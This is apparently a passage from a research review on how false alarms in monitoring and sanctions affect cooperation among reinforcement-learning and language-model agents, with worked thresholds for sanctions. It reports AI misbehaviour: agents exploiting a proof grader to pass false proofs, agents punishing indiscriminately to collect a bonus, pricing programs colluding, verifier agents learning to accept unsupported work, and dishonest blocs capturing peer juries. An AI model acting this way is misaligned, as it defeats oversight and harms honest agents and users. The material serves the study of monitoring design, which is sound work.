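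Rewards also become noisier, so the agent needs more experience to detect the advantage of cooperating. A common rough test for ruling out chance requires the difference to be twice its standard error. To meet it, the agent would have to try each action about seven times with α at 5%, but about 120 times with α at 20%. Its partners are learning too, so the early trials may no longer reflect how they behave. If a few false penalties push the agent's estimate for cooperating below its estimate for defecting, it mostly stops cooperating and collects little of the evidence that would correct the mistake.

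### How agents come to punish cooperators

In Dasgupta and Musolesi's populations with direct punishment, much of the early punishment fell on cooperators. Agents began to target their punishment better after about 140 episodes, but cooperation didn't rise quickly until around episode 350. Dasgupta and Musolesi think the early unjust punishment discouraged cooperation. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group in which agents could not punish cooperators.

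Third-party punishment produced cooperation sooner, but unjust punishment never disappeared, and its share of all punishment grew as defectors became rarer. Random exploration may explain part of this, since the punishing networks still chose at random in at least 20% of decisions. But the same setting applied to direct punishment, which eventually fell almost entirely on defectors.

Populations with both kinds of punishment cooperated most but earned least, because every interaction gave two chances to punish someone wrongly. A designer who chose among the three systems by cooperation rate alone would have picked the one that gave agents the lowest total reward.

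In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trained 12 actor-critic agents to look for berries on a grid, with eight playing at a time. One of the 24 berry types was poisonous, but the poison took 100 steps to work, and agents without a rule against eating it never learned to avoid it. In other populations, an agent that ate the poisonous berry appeared to the others in a different colour, and they could profit by punishing it. These agents learned to avoid the berry, so an early penalty can help agents learn to avoid a delayed harm.

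In this game, the group lost 20 points from a correct punishment and 55 from a wrong one. The environment marked offenders without error, so every wrong punishment came from the agents' imperfect learning. Wrong punishments became rare early in training, but some populations later relapsed into punishing indiscriminately. None relapsed when Köster and colleagues added a "silly rule", a ban on one harmless berry. The extra rule gave agents more offences to practise punishing.

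### Learning a norm from other agents' sanctions

The environment defined the offence in those two studies, but *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) lets the group define it. In one of the paper's games, 16 agents plant and eat berries, which grow faster when most are the same colour. Agents can hit one another with a beam that freezes the target, and a second hit soon afterwards takes 10 points from the target. Every agent can see every sanction.

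Each agent trains a classifier network to predict from these records whether the group would punish what another agent is doing. The agent gets a small bonus for punishing when its classifier predicts punishment, and loses twice as much for punishing otherwise. Groups with the classifier earned more than groups that used the same actor-critic method without it. They didn't punish less, so the improvement must have come from how they used punishment.

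Vinitsky and colleagues compare how likely an agent is to be hit when it free-rides with how likely it is to be hit when it plants the dominant colour, and call the difference a "teaching signal". The two probabilities correspond to p and α, and the signal is zero when they are equal. But agents also hit one another just to get at the berries, so not every hit on a cooperator was a false alarm.

The classifiers worked well only if Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training them after a fixed number of steps. In a second game, where training continued, the group's reward rose sharply and then decayed. Agents may have kept hitting cooperators at random while exploring, so that the classifiers learned to label cooperation as something the group disapproved of, and false alarms became part of the norm. Or the classifiers may have lost the ability to recognise free riding once it was rare. The experiment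 couldn't show which explanation was right.

The second explanation fits the other two studies. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that third-party punishers stayed inaccurate because cooperation spread before they had seen enough defectors, and Köster and colleagues' silly rule may have helped by providing a steady supply of offences. Rosu and Wang's AI auditor needed honest models in its training to keep false alarms low, and agents that learn to punish while they work may also need a steady supply of real or staged offences.

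### A separate detector

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a rule for punishing, so they don't have to discover punishment through trial and error. Each agent trains a detector to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt its own reward most. If the detector gives an action a higher probability than a uniform guess would, the agent treats the action as a defection and imposes a penalty that grows with the predicted harm. This definition of defection could produce false alarms in a market, where an honest competitor's sale also reduces an agent's reward.

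Tang and colleagues tested the method, called APC, in a public goods game and four grid games with two to 12 actor-critic agents. They compared it with seven other learning methods, all of which also let agents punish. In the grid games, agents trained with APC learned to cooperate faster than the others, or learned when the others did not. With most of the other methods, agents never learned to punish effectively. One of those methods rewarded agents for enforcing a norm, and in the coin game both of its agents ended up punishing every action to collect the bonus for punishing instead of coins.

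The most relevant test replaced the trained detector with an untrained one, whose flags were essentially arbitrary. The table shows the group's total reward from each game, before subtracting any penalties.

| Game | Agents | Trained detector | Untrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 2 | 24.6 | 0.01 |
| Clearing snow | 4 | 119.6 | 31.8 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 19.0 | 0.01 |
| Berry foraging | 12 | 439.3 | 60.6 |

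The figures leave out penalties, so the agents must have behaved differently. In the stag hunt, an agent can always earn 1 point by catching a hare alone, so a total near zero means the agents hardly hunted. The other three agents could together take up to 1.2 points from an agent in one step, and arbitrary penalties of that size may have discouraged hunting. The coin game is harder to interpret. Each coin earns 1 point, but taking one of the other agent's colour makes that agent lose 2, so two agents that take every coin also end up with about zero.

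An untrained detector also misses real defections, so this test changes p and α together. It compares only a good detector with a useless one, so it provides little evidence about a monitor with an α of 5%.

In the public goods game, false alarms could do serious harm even if agents still learned to cooperate. Five agents can each contribute 1 point, which the game triples and shares equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own point, so an agent gains 0.4 by free riding. Tang and colleagues set the penalty at 0.7 points, and each of the other four agents can impose it. An agent therefore does better by contributing if 4 × 0.7 × (p − α) exceeds 0.4, which only requires p − α to be above one seventh. With p at 95%, agents would still do better by contributing even if α were 80%.

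But punishers in this game also lose 0.7 points per penalty, so if everyone contributes, each agent loses an average of 5.6α points per round to false alarms. Each agent gains 2 points from full cooperation. An α of 20% would wipe out 56% of that gain, and an α of 36% would wipe out all of it, even though the agents would still have a reason to contribute.

APC also punishes an agent less often when the agent's flagged conduct doesn't decline. This could protect an honest agent that a detector keeps flagging, since it has no misconduct to give up, but it also reduces punishment for an agent that keeps cheating. Tang and colleagues tested the rule on agents that always defected, always cooperated or acted at random, but not on a cooperator that the detector persistently misjudged.

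### When agents misread one another

Economists have come closer to varying the quality of monitoring. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two Q-learning programs choose how much to produce in a market like Green and Porter's, where a low price can mean either a cheating rival or weak demand. The programs learned to hold back production and to start price wars when the price fell, even when weak demand was the only cause. Cooperation between these programs harms customers, but false alarms disrupt it in the same way that they disrupt cooperation among honest AI systems.

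The programs' profits reached about 76 when demand varied a little and 72 when it varied a lot, on a scale where 0 is ordinary competition and 100 is a perfect cartel. Calvano and colleagues compared these results with versions where demand was steady or the programs had data on each other's output, and attributed a loss of about 9 points to imperfect monitoring when demand varied a little and 17 when it varied a lot. Cooperation weakened but didn't collapse. The programs stored only the last price, but they had learned to punish less as the price recovered, so each price war faded out.

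Misreading did more damage in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025), which also used two Q-learning sellers. When only one seller could see whether demand was high or low, profits were 43% lower than when both could. With more patient sellers (a discount factor of 0.96 instead of 0.76), the loss was only 4%. The seller that couldn't see demand seems to have treated the other's price changes as cheating and retaliated with low prices. This is Ye's explanation, but Ye didn't measure retaliation separately in the simulation.

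### Is it a collapse of trust?

Trust collapse here means that agents stop cooperating because false alarms have led them to expect bad treatment whatever they do. Learning agents often end up defecting on each other without any false alarms, so mutual defection alone isn't evidence of trust collapse. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), two Q-learning players can settle into either high cooperation or full defection depending only on their learning rate and discount factor.

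Punishment can also cause mass defection even when it falls only on defectors. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, placed 10,000 Q-learning agents on a grid, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Cooperators punished each defecting neighbour with a probability of 20%. Without punishment, about 47% of agents cooperated. When punishing reduced the punisher's own payoff only slightly, cooperation rose smoothly as the penalty grew.

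When punishing another agent took 0.4 points from the punisher and mutual cooperation was worth 1 point, a penalty of 0.62 left almost no agents cooperating, while a penalty of 0.63 led to a high level of cooperation. Below this threshold, agents learned to defect because cooperators lost points by punishing others. Near such a threshold, a few false alarms might lead a whole population to defect by narrowing the gap in punishment between defectors and cooperators, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test this.

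Errors can reduce cooperation by helping an agent learn its own incentives, without any loss of trust. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) pairs a Q-learning agent with a partner that plays grim trigger. If the partner never errs, the agent learns grim trigger too, even when it heavily discounts the future. If the partner makes the wrong move 1% of the time, the same short-sighted agent learns always to defect. The errors restart cooperation often enough for the agent to discover that defecting earns it more reward at its low discount factor.

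The best evidence for a real collapse comes from agents that hold explicit beliefs about their partners. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) used active inference, a method in which an agent chooses actions partly for reward and partly to reduce its uncertainty. Pairs of agents played 5,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and the researchers randomly reversed between 0% and 25% of moves. One type of agent treated every move as intended, while the other estimated what its partner had meant to do.

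With 5% of moves reversed, pairs that estimated intentions cooperated more. Between 10% and 15%, their rate of mutual cooperation dropped to 25%, below that of the simpler agents. Reversed moves alone don't explain this drop, since at 15% two players that always meant to cooperate would still both do so in 72% of rounds (0.85²). Cooperation didn't collapse this way against a partner that played tit-for-tat, whose rule never changed.

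Bayes' rule helps explain the fragility. If errors reverse 10% of moves, an agent that sees a single defection should blame an error only if it was already more than 90% sure that its partner meant to cooperate. Otherwise the defection was more likely deliberate, and the agent retaliates. The retaliation gives its partner reason to trust it less in turn.

That is close to a collapse of trust, but false alarms did not cause it. The reversed moves were real but unintended defections, like the faulty advertisement for a thirty-year filter, and both agents saw them correctly. Defecting was also the agents' only way to punish.

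### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies the false-alarm rate of a sanction while holding everything else fixed. Many make false alarms impossible, including Zhao and colleagues' model and *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026), a punishment method for public goods games that takes reward only from agents that actually defected. In other studies the errors arise from learning, so their frequency changes along with the rest of the agents' behavior. *The cost of noise* (2021) did raise the noise in punishment directly and found that gains fell by 45%, but it studied people rather than reinforcement-learning agents.

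Such an experiment would take little compute. Five agents could play Tang and colleagues' public goods game with a simulated monitor in place of the learned detector. The researchers would keep p at 95% and train separate populations with α at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. They would need dozens of runs at each level, because cooperation may collapse in only some runs, and an average would hide this. They should report cooperation and total reward separately.

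Testing one more population would show whether false alarms do more than weaken the incentive to cooperate. The gap between p and α is 75 percentage points both when p is 75% and α is 0% and when p is 95% and α is 20%, so the average incentive is identical and the penalties are about equally noisy. If the population with false alarms cooperated less, the false alarms would be causing some additional harm.

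The researchers could test whether that harm was lost trust by adding agents that see others wrongly punished but never receive a false penalty themselves. They could also move trained agents into a group where the monitor makes no mistakes. If the bystanders contributed less, or the transferred agents were slow to resume contributing, the agents would have learned to expect unfair treatment. If neither happened, the damage would be limited to the penalties and the weaker incentive.

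## How do language-model agents lose and regain trust?

Language-model agents can change how they treat a partner after a single bad experience, because they can read and reason about notes on earlier rounds. A reinforcement-learning agent usually needs many penalties to do the same. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured how six language models responded to a teammate's mistakes in a game where agents had to pay for every check on one another.

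### A game where each check costs a coin

In Chen's game, four agents (A, B, C and D) need a four-part password to escape from a room. Each part is the answer to a simple arithmetic puzzle, and each agent knows only its own puzzle. It can see which agents have endorsed an answer to each of the other three puzzles, but not the answer itself.

In each round, an agent can do nothing, pay one coin to see and solve another agent's puzzle, or volunteer a complete password. If the password is right, all surviving agents escape, but if it is wrong, the volunteer dies. If nobody volunteers, the game kills a random agent. Every agent starts with four coins and scores the number it has left if it escapes, or zero otherwise.

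A, B and C run the model that Chen is testing, while D follows a script that determines whether its answers are right or wrong. Nobody tells the other agents when D is wrong. They may notice that an agent that checked D's puzzle endorsed a different answer, or that a volunteer died, though a death shows only that some part of the password was wrong.

The agents carry a summary of past games into each new game. Some models check a lot whatever their teammates do, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of past games. The less a model checks compared with its memoryless version, the more it trusts its teammates.

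In some runs D was always right. The others each lasted 11 games, and D was wrong in only the first game, the first two, the first three, the fourth and fifth, or the first and fifth. The table shows the total number of checks A, B and C made per game, excluding games in which D was wrong. The last column therefore covers the ten games after D's only mistake.

| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in game 1 only |
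|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

With a reliable D, the first four models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. GPT-5.4 mini cut its checking by about 40%, from an already low level. Gemini 2.5 Flash cut its checking only slightly, and that drop could be due to chance.

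A mistake in the first game made it harder for D to earn trust. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept checking about as much as its memoryless version, even though D was right in all ten later games. GPT-5.1 and the two Claude models still checked significantly less than their memoryless versions, so D's later record did earn some trust from them. Mistakes also damaged trust that had already formed. When D was right in three games and then wrong in two, Opus's average rose from 1.3 checks to 2.5 and Sonnet's from 2.2 to 2.9.

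### Suspicion that falls on blameless teammates

D's mistakes were real, so checking D more was not a false alarm. Extra checks on A, B and C are closer to false alarms, because those agents had done nothing to deserve them. Chen compares this spillover to collective punishment and warns that a single unreliable member can increase the effort a whole system puts into checking.

Chen measured the share of checks aimed at D's puzzle to see which agent the models suspected. After D's mistake in game 1, this share was 48% for GPT-5.1, compared with 7% for its memoryless version, and 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 3% for its memoryless version. The share stayed at about 25% for both Claude models. Chen concludes that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrate their checks on the agent that made the mistake, while the Claude models recheck the whole team.

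The number of checks shows a different pattern. Multiplying each model's total by these shares gives the approximate number of checks on D and on the others.

| Model | Checks on D, always right | Checks on D, wrong in game 1 | Checks on the others, D always right | Checks on the others, D wrong in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
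| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Chen classes as targeting the culprit, more than tripled its checks on blameless teammates, the largest increase of any model. Sonnet made no more checks of any kind than when D was always right. The two analyses disagree because Chen compares each model's shares with those of its memoryless version, whereas the table compares each model with itself in a team where nothing went wrong. The table's comparison is better for estimating the harm to bystanders because it shows what D's mistake changed. But Chen ran each model only five times with a reliable D and ten times with each pattern of mistakes, so small differences in the table mean little.

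Some of the wider suspicion was also reasonable. If a volunteer dies, any of the four parts may have been wrong, so an agent that checks everyone is looking for the cause. When D was wrong in both of the first two games, the evidence against D was clearer, and the Claude models aimed more than half of their checks at its puzzle. Their checks on the others fell to about one per game, fewer than when D was always right. Clearer evidence about who is at fault may therefore protect the rest of the team from suspicion.

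Chen did not test a false accusation against D, but the slow return of trust after game 1 is a reasonable first guess at what would follow a false alarm. The other agents would see the same signs as they did after a real mistake, and from game 2 onwards a check on D would confirm that its answer was right in either case. A direct test would keep D's answers right and show the others a false sign of a mistake.

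### How trust returns

The models grew less suspicious of D as it kept giving right answers, but at game 11 most were still more suspicious of it than of a reliable partner. A partner that began with a mistake earned trust more slowly than one with a clean record, which earned it within a few games.

The spacing of mistakes mattered more than their number. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D when D was wrong in games 1 and 2, but only 24% when D was wrong in games 1 and 5, about the same as after a single mistake. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. These averages exaggerate the contrast a little, because those for spaced-out mistakes include games 2 to 4, when D had made only one mistake. But the second mistake in game 5 seems to have had almost no effect on Sonnet.

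Chen suggests that this happens because agents remember a partner through a short summary. Two mistakes in a row are easier to summarise as "D is unreliable" than two scattered ones, which form a less clear pattern. The explanation is plausible, but Chen didn't test it. One test would be to give the agents a complete record instead of a summary.

If false alarms work the same way, they would hurt unusual honest systems most, because false alarms about these systems tend to come in clusters, while those about typical systems are scattered.

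A good record before the mistakes helped with only some models. In games 9 to 11, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at D if the mistakes had come in games 4 and 5, after three good games, and 55% if they had come in games 1 and 2. The order was reversed for GPT-5.1 (92% and 82%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (43% and 21%). Chen thinks GPT-5.1 and Gemini hold a betrayal of established trust against a partner for longer. But mistakes in games 4 and 5 were also three games more recent, which could also explain the result.

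### What constant checking costs

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never learned to trust, scored lowest under every pattern of mistakes, and GPT-5.1 scored highest. Gemini's agents averaged 0.7 to 1.2 coins per game, compared with 2.6 to 3.8 for GPT-5.1's.

The price of the checks explains only part of the gap. When D was reliable, Flash's three agents made 5.7 checks in total, or 1.9 each, which would have left each agent with about 2.1 coins if it had always escaped. Their actual score was 0.86 because they often died. In the runs where D made mistakes, Flash's agents survived 44% of the time and GPT-5.1's survived 84%. The game killed an agent at random when nobody volunteered, which caused 99% of Flash's deaths and 68% of GPT-5.1's. The remaining deaths followed a wrong password.

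Chen argues from this that requiring agents to check one another as much as possible is not a safety policy. The result shows that checking can be harmful even when it prevents nearly all wrong answers. But delay is deadly in this game, and agents make few errors on its one- and two-digit sums. Constant checking might be better where a wrong answer does more harm than a delay, as in choosing a medical treatment. Flash is also a smaller model, and it may have been slow to volunteer for reasons unrelated to trust. Testing whether it volunteers sooner when its checks are limited would help settle that.

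Among the other models, the best choice depended on how often D was wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.8 with a reliable D but 1.9 when D was wrong twice, whether in games 1 and 2 or in games 1 and 5. Sonnet scored 3.1 with a reliable D and 2.7 in both cases where D was wrong. If false alarms cause the same reaction as real mistakes, a group with an inaccurate monitor would do better with agents like Sonnet.

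These rankings are already dated because all three developers have released newer models, but the method should remain useful for longer, since anyone with access to a model can repeat the test before putting that model in a team.

### When one agent can punish the others

Chen's agents could check one another but not impose penalties. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) added penalties to the public goods game described earlier and used five agents instead of four. In some groups, one agent was the manager. It saw what each agent contributed, while the others saw only the total. The manager could spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishment, and each token spent took 3 from its target. It had a second budget of the same size for rewards.

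xAI's Grok 3 contributed something in only 16% of cases in groups without a manager, but in 100% of cases in groups with a manager who could punish. However, the groups with a manager could also exchange messages, while the others could not. In a separate test without a manager, letting Grok agents communicate raised their cooperation from 4.5% to 95%. So communication may account for most of the change that Seyedin and colleagues attribute to punishment.

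A comparison of mixed groups is cleaner because the agents could communicate whether or not they had a manager. Each mix contained five of the study's six models. With an elected manager, every mix cooperated 99% to 100% of the time. Without one, cooperation was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in the mixes that included Alibaba's Qwen Plus, which never contributed when it played only with copies of itself and could not communicate. It was only 0.5 points lower in the mix without Qwen. Enforcement therefore seems to matter mostly when a group contains an agent inclined to cheat.

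Seyedin and colleagues also varied what agents learned about a punishment. In the most open version, everyone saw who lost tokens, how many and the manager's reason. In the anonymous version, the target saw only that it had lost tokens. When punishment was anonymous, four of the models broke more of their promises about how much they would contribute. The rate rose from 0% to 2.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 0% to 2.4% for GPT-4o, from 0% to 4.3% for Grok and from 4.2% to 7.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek V3 stayed at 0%, and Qwen broke about 21% of its promises either way.

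Explaining penalties may therefore help keep agents honest. In the experiments with people, wrongly punished contributors also seemed to react less badly when they could see the false record. But Seyedin and colleagues ran each version only five times and didn't estimate the uncertainty. Two of their tests had the same basic setup, with no manager and no communication, yet Gemini cooperated 96% of the time in one and 55.5% in the other, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

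False alarms were hardly possible in this game, because the manager always saw the true contributions. A manager could punish a contributor unfairly, but not because the record was wrong.

### Agents that police too little

Teams of language-model agents often have the opposite problem, in which no agent checks or objects. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so no program could meet both requirements. Srinivasan and colleagues measured the share of sepsis cases each program caught.

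An agent working alone usually caught more cases than a team with a manager and eight coders, each responsible for one part of the program. The share of cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6. The gap was 5 points or less with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the whole program, seen it miss patients and tried to fix it. Teams using Mythos Preview did each of these less often than single agents. Across the five models, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The researchers observed these behaviours without controlling them, so this doesn't prove they caused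 the gap. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant.

Peer review did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues gave each coder its own reviewer, had coders review one another, or had the manager review everything. They tested each arrangement with ordinary instructions and with instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close the gap either.

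The best solution combined a written safety specification with one coder who had the authority to change any part of the program. On the sepsis task, this caught an average of 32 points more of the cases than the ordinary team did, compared with a 24-point advantage for a single agent. A group may therefore get better policing by giving one member the job than by giving it to everyone. However, a program that treats every patient would catch all the sepsis cases, and the safety score doesn't penalise overtreatment or unnecessary objections, so the result gives little indication of how many false alarms that coder would raise.

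This seems to conflict with Chen's finding that some agents check far too much. But Chen's agents had an explicit option to check a teammate and could die from a wrong answer, while the coders were told to finish one part of a program. How much agents police one another may depend as much on their roles and incentives as on the underlying model.

Success can also teach agents to stop checking when they shouldn't. *PROVE* (2026) studied agents that verify one another's work and are supposed to reject anything without the required evidence. When feedback rewarded them for accepting unsupported work, they learned to accept it. In Chen's game, a similar adjustment to good results was useful because D was reliable. In *PROVE*, further training with fewer than 200 interactions cut acceptance of unsupported work from 65.0% to 1.0% on new sequences of tasks. Task success did not detectably change,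 which suggests that the trained agents weren't rejecting much good work, but task success measures false alarms only indirectly.

Penalties for false reports could lead agents to stay silent more often. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a simulated marketplace in which an agent pays 1 point to file a complaint. If the adjudicator finds the accused guilty, the victim receives 3 points, and if the complaint is false or invalid, the filer pays a further 2. A victim therefore gains 2 points if it wins and loses 3 if it doesn't, so to maximise its points it should complain only when it thinks its chance of winning is above 60%. A bystander gets no compensation, so it loses a point even when its complaint is right.

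Ending individual policing would prevent these false accusations, but it may leave cooperation without support. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), each agent knew only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so it couldn't single out a defector. When simulated users copied the strategies that earned most, larger groups ended up with mostly selfish strategies and low total earnings. The study didn't test individual sanctions, so it doesn't show how much they would have helped.

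### Objectors without power, and juries with it

Objecting to misconduct achieves little if nobody acts on the objection. In a Google DeepMind simulation, 100 agents worked together on 71 open mathematical problems. One agent discovered how to make the grading program accept a false proof. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how others learned the method from a shared library of accepted proofs. Some agents challenged the cheating, but they could not enforce the rules. They had a tool for reporting grievances, but nobody was actively monitoring it, according to Import AI (2026).

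Evidence from simulated markets also favours enforcement over instructions. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) cites an experiment in which enforced rules reduced severe collusion among agents from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while written principles against collusion made no reliable difference.

Google DeepMind gave agents such powers in a later study, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, which again had 100 agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) reports that without governance tools, 44% to 50% of all proofs were fraudulent. With the tools, the agents retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender and sanctioned no honest agents. Nobody had specifically told them to monitor one another.

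That result is excellent, but the task made false alarms unusually easy to avoid. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so checking an accused agent's work could settle the accusation, much as recomputing a gradient does. Agents judging a product claim or a business deal would seldom have such clear evidence.

When about half of the agents formed a dishonest bloc, they took over the peer juries that decided on sanctions and used them to remove honest agents. These removals were malicious, so more accurate evidence would not have prevented them.

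Smaller blocs could also be dangerous if they can choose when to accuse. Suppose five randomly chosen agents form a jury and decide by majority. If 20% of a large population is dishonest and votes together, the bloc controls about 6% of juries. But if it can bring 20 separate cases against the same honest agent, it has a 70% chance of controlling at least one of the juries. Limiting repeat accusations or choosing jurors from outside the group would reduce this risk. In Google DeepMind's simulations, both independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeovers better than ordinary peer juries.

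## Where should the threshold for a sanction be set?

In Google DeepMind's simulation, a computer could settle an accusation by checking the disputed proof. Most groups have to act on weaker evidence, such as a score or a few flags, so they need a rule for how much evidence is enough.

### One decision about one system

Suppose a monitor must decide whether to exclude one system, and the decision won't change how any other system behaves. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, derives the best rule for legal decisions of this type, such as whether to license a nuclear power plant. Applied to mutual policing, the rule is to impose the sanction if

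likelihood ratio > ((1 − π)/π) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The cost of a miss is the harm that the sanction would have prevented.

If 1% of systems are dishonest and a miss is as harmful as a false alarm, the cut-off for exclusion is a likelihood ratio of 99. A flag from a monitor that catches 95% of dishonest systems (p) and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones (α) has a ratio of only 19, so one flag doesn't justify exclusion, but two independent flags do (19 × 19 = 361). If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the cut-off falls to about 5 and one flag is enough. The group would then be right to exclude flagged systems even though about 84% of them are honest.

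The cut-off also depends on the sanction and the system. An extra check does little harm to an honest system, so weak evidence can justify a check but not exclusion. The cut-off is higher for the hospital with rare patients because nobody else can replace its data.

One common shortcut is to sanction whenever guilt is more likely than innocence. This treats false alarms and missed violations as equally costly, which Kaplow thinks is seldom true. Another is to fix the false-alarm rate at a customary 5%, which ignores both the costs of errors and the base rate of violations. *Error Costs, Legal Standards of Proof and Statistical Significance* finds that such fixed levels generally don't match the best standard of proof, and recommends likelihood ratios instead.

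### When systems respond to the rule

A known rule also affects who cheats and who joins. Suppose a system gains g per round by cheating, honest membership is worth b per round, and each flag brings a sanction that costs the flagged system s. As in the cartel example, cheating doesn't pay if

s(p − α) ≥ g

An honest system loses αs per round on average to false alarms, so it stays only if

αs ≤ b

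The sanction must therefore be at least g/(p − α) and at most b/α. A sanction can meet both conditions only if

p/α ≥ 1 + g/b

Each honest member loses g/(p/α − 1) per round under the smallest sanction that deters cheating. The table compares two monitors when g is 2 and b is 3.

| | p = 95%, α = 5% | p = 50%, α = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 19 | 1.67 |
| Smallest sanction that deters cheating | 2.2 | 10 |
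| Largest sanction honest systems will accept | 60 | 10 |
| Honest system's average loss per round at the smallest sanction | 0.11 | 3 |

With the less accurate monitor, only a sanction of exactly 10 meets both conditions, and it takes away everything an honest member gains by taking part. If α rose to 31%, no sanction would meet both. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* bases sanctions on the principle that the offender should lose more than it gains. When the monitor makes errors, the sanction must be at least 1/(p − α) times the gain, which is 1.1 times for the accurate monitor and 5 times for the less accurate one.

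This simple model assumes that every system knows the error rates, cares only about its average payoff and has the same g and b. The deterrence condition comes from the economics of law enforcement. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) state it for fines in the dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of*, and credit Png (1986) with emphasising that both kinds of error weaken deterrence. They add that mistaken convictions also discourage people from useful activities.

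Honest members may face different risks of a false alarm. Suppose the hospital with rare patients has an α of 20%, while the other members have 5%. Under a 2.2-point sanction, just large enough to deter the others, the hospital loses an average of 0.44 points per round when honest, four times as much as they do. The sanction also gives the hospital less reason to stay honest. Because it is already flagged so often when honest, cheating would raise its expected penalty by only 1.7 points, less than the 2 it would gain.

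An honest system may also change its conduct to avoid flags. Polinsky and Shavell cite work by Craswell and Calfee showing that people who fear a mistaken verdict often take excessive precautions. The hospital might leave its rare cases out of the training data so that its gradients look normal. Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, gives a similar example of doctors who avoid high-risk patients because they fear mistaken liability. A group that counts only its false alarms would overlook the loss from such precautions.

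Kaplow shows that requiring stronger evidence can even increase the number of innocent people punished, because more of them take part. Suppose a monitor with an α of 20% drives away 900 of 1,000 honest systems and flags 20 of the remaining 100 in each round. With an α of 5%, 900 might stay and the monitor would flag 45. Honest systems would be much better off in the second case, despite the additional false alarms.

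When the purpose of a sanction is to influence behaviour, the base rate drops out of Kaplow's rule. The cut-off becomes

(honest systems driven out × loss from each) / (cheats deterred × gain from each)

where both numbers are responses to the same small rise in the chance of a sanction. If a rise of one percentage point would drive out 30 honest systems or deter ten cheats, and each departure costs as much as each deterred cheat saves, the cut-off is 3. This is far below the 99 that applies to a single decision with equal costs and a base rate of 1%.

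The right threshold for a sanction depends on whether owners will change their agents in response. If nobody will repair a faulty agent, the only benefit of excluding it is preventing future harm, so the base rate of faults matters. If owners adjust their agents to the rules, the sanction's effect on other agents matters more. Many groups contain both kinds of agent and have to balance the thresholds that suit each.

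### Waiting for more flags

A group can strengthen its evidence by waiting for more flags. Suppose a weaker monitor, with an α of 5% and a p of 50%, checks each system ten times and errs independently each time. The group removes a system as soon as that system has received the required number of flags.

| Flags required | Honest systems removed | Cheats removed | Average checks before a cheat's removal or the end |
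|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 99.9% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 8.6% | 98.9% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 1.2% | 94.5% | 5.9 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 82.8% | 7.5 |

In a network of 1,000 systems with ten cheats, waiting for three flags instead of one saves about 386 honest systems over ten rounds, but gives the cheats about 39 more rounds of cheating in total. Over that period, waiting is worthwhile unless one round of cheating does at least ten times as much harm as the loss of an honest member.

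Waiting for more evidence is sometimes dangerous, because an agent that can delete a client's only records may need just one round to do it. In that case, the group can block the agent's ability to delete records the first time it is flagged, and keep collecting evidence before deciding whether to exclude it.

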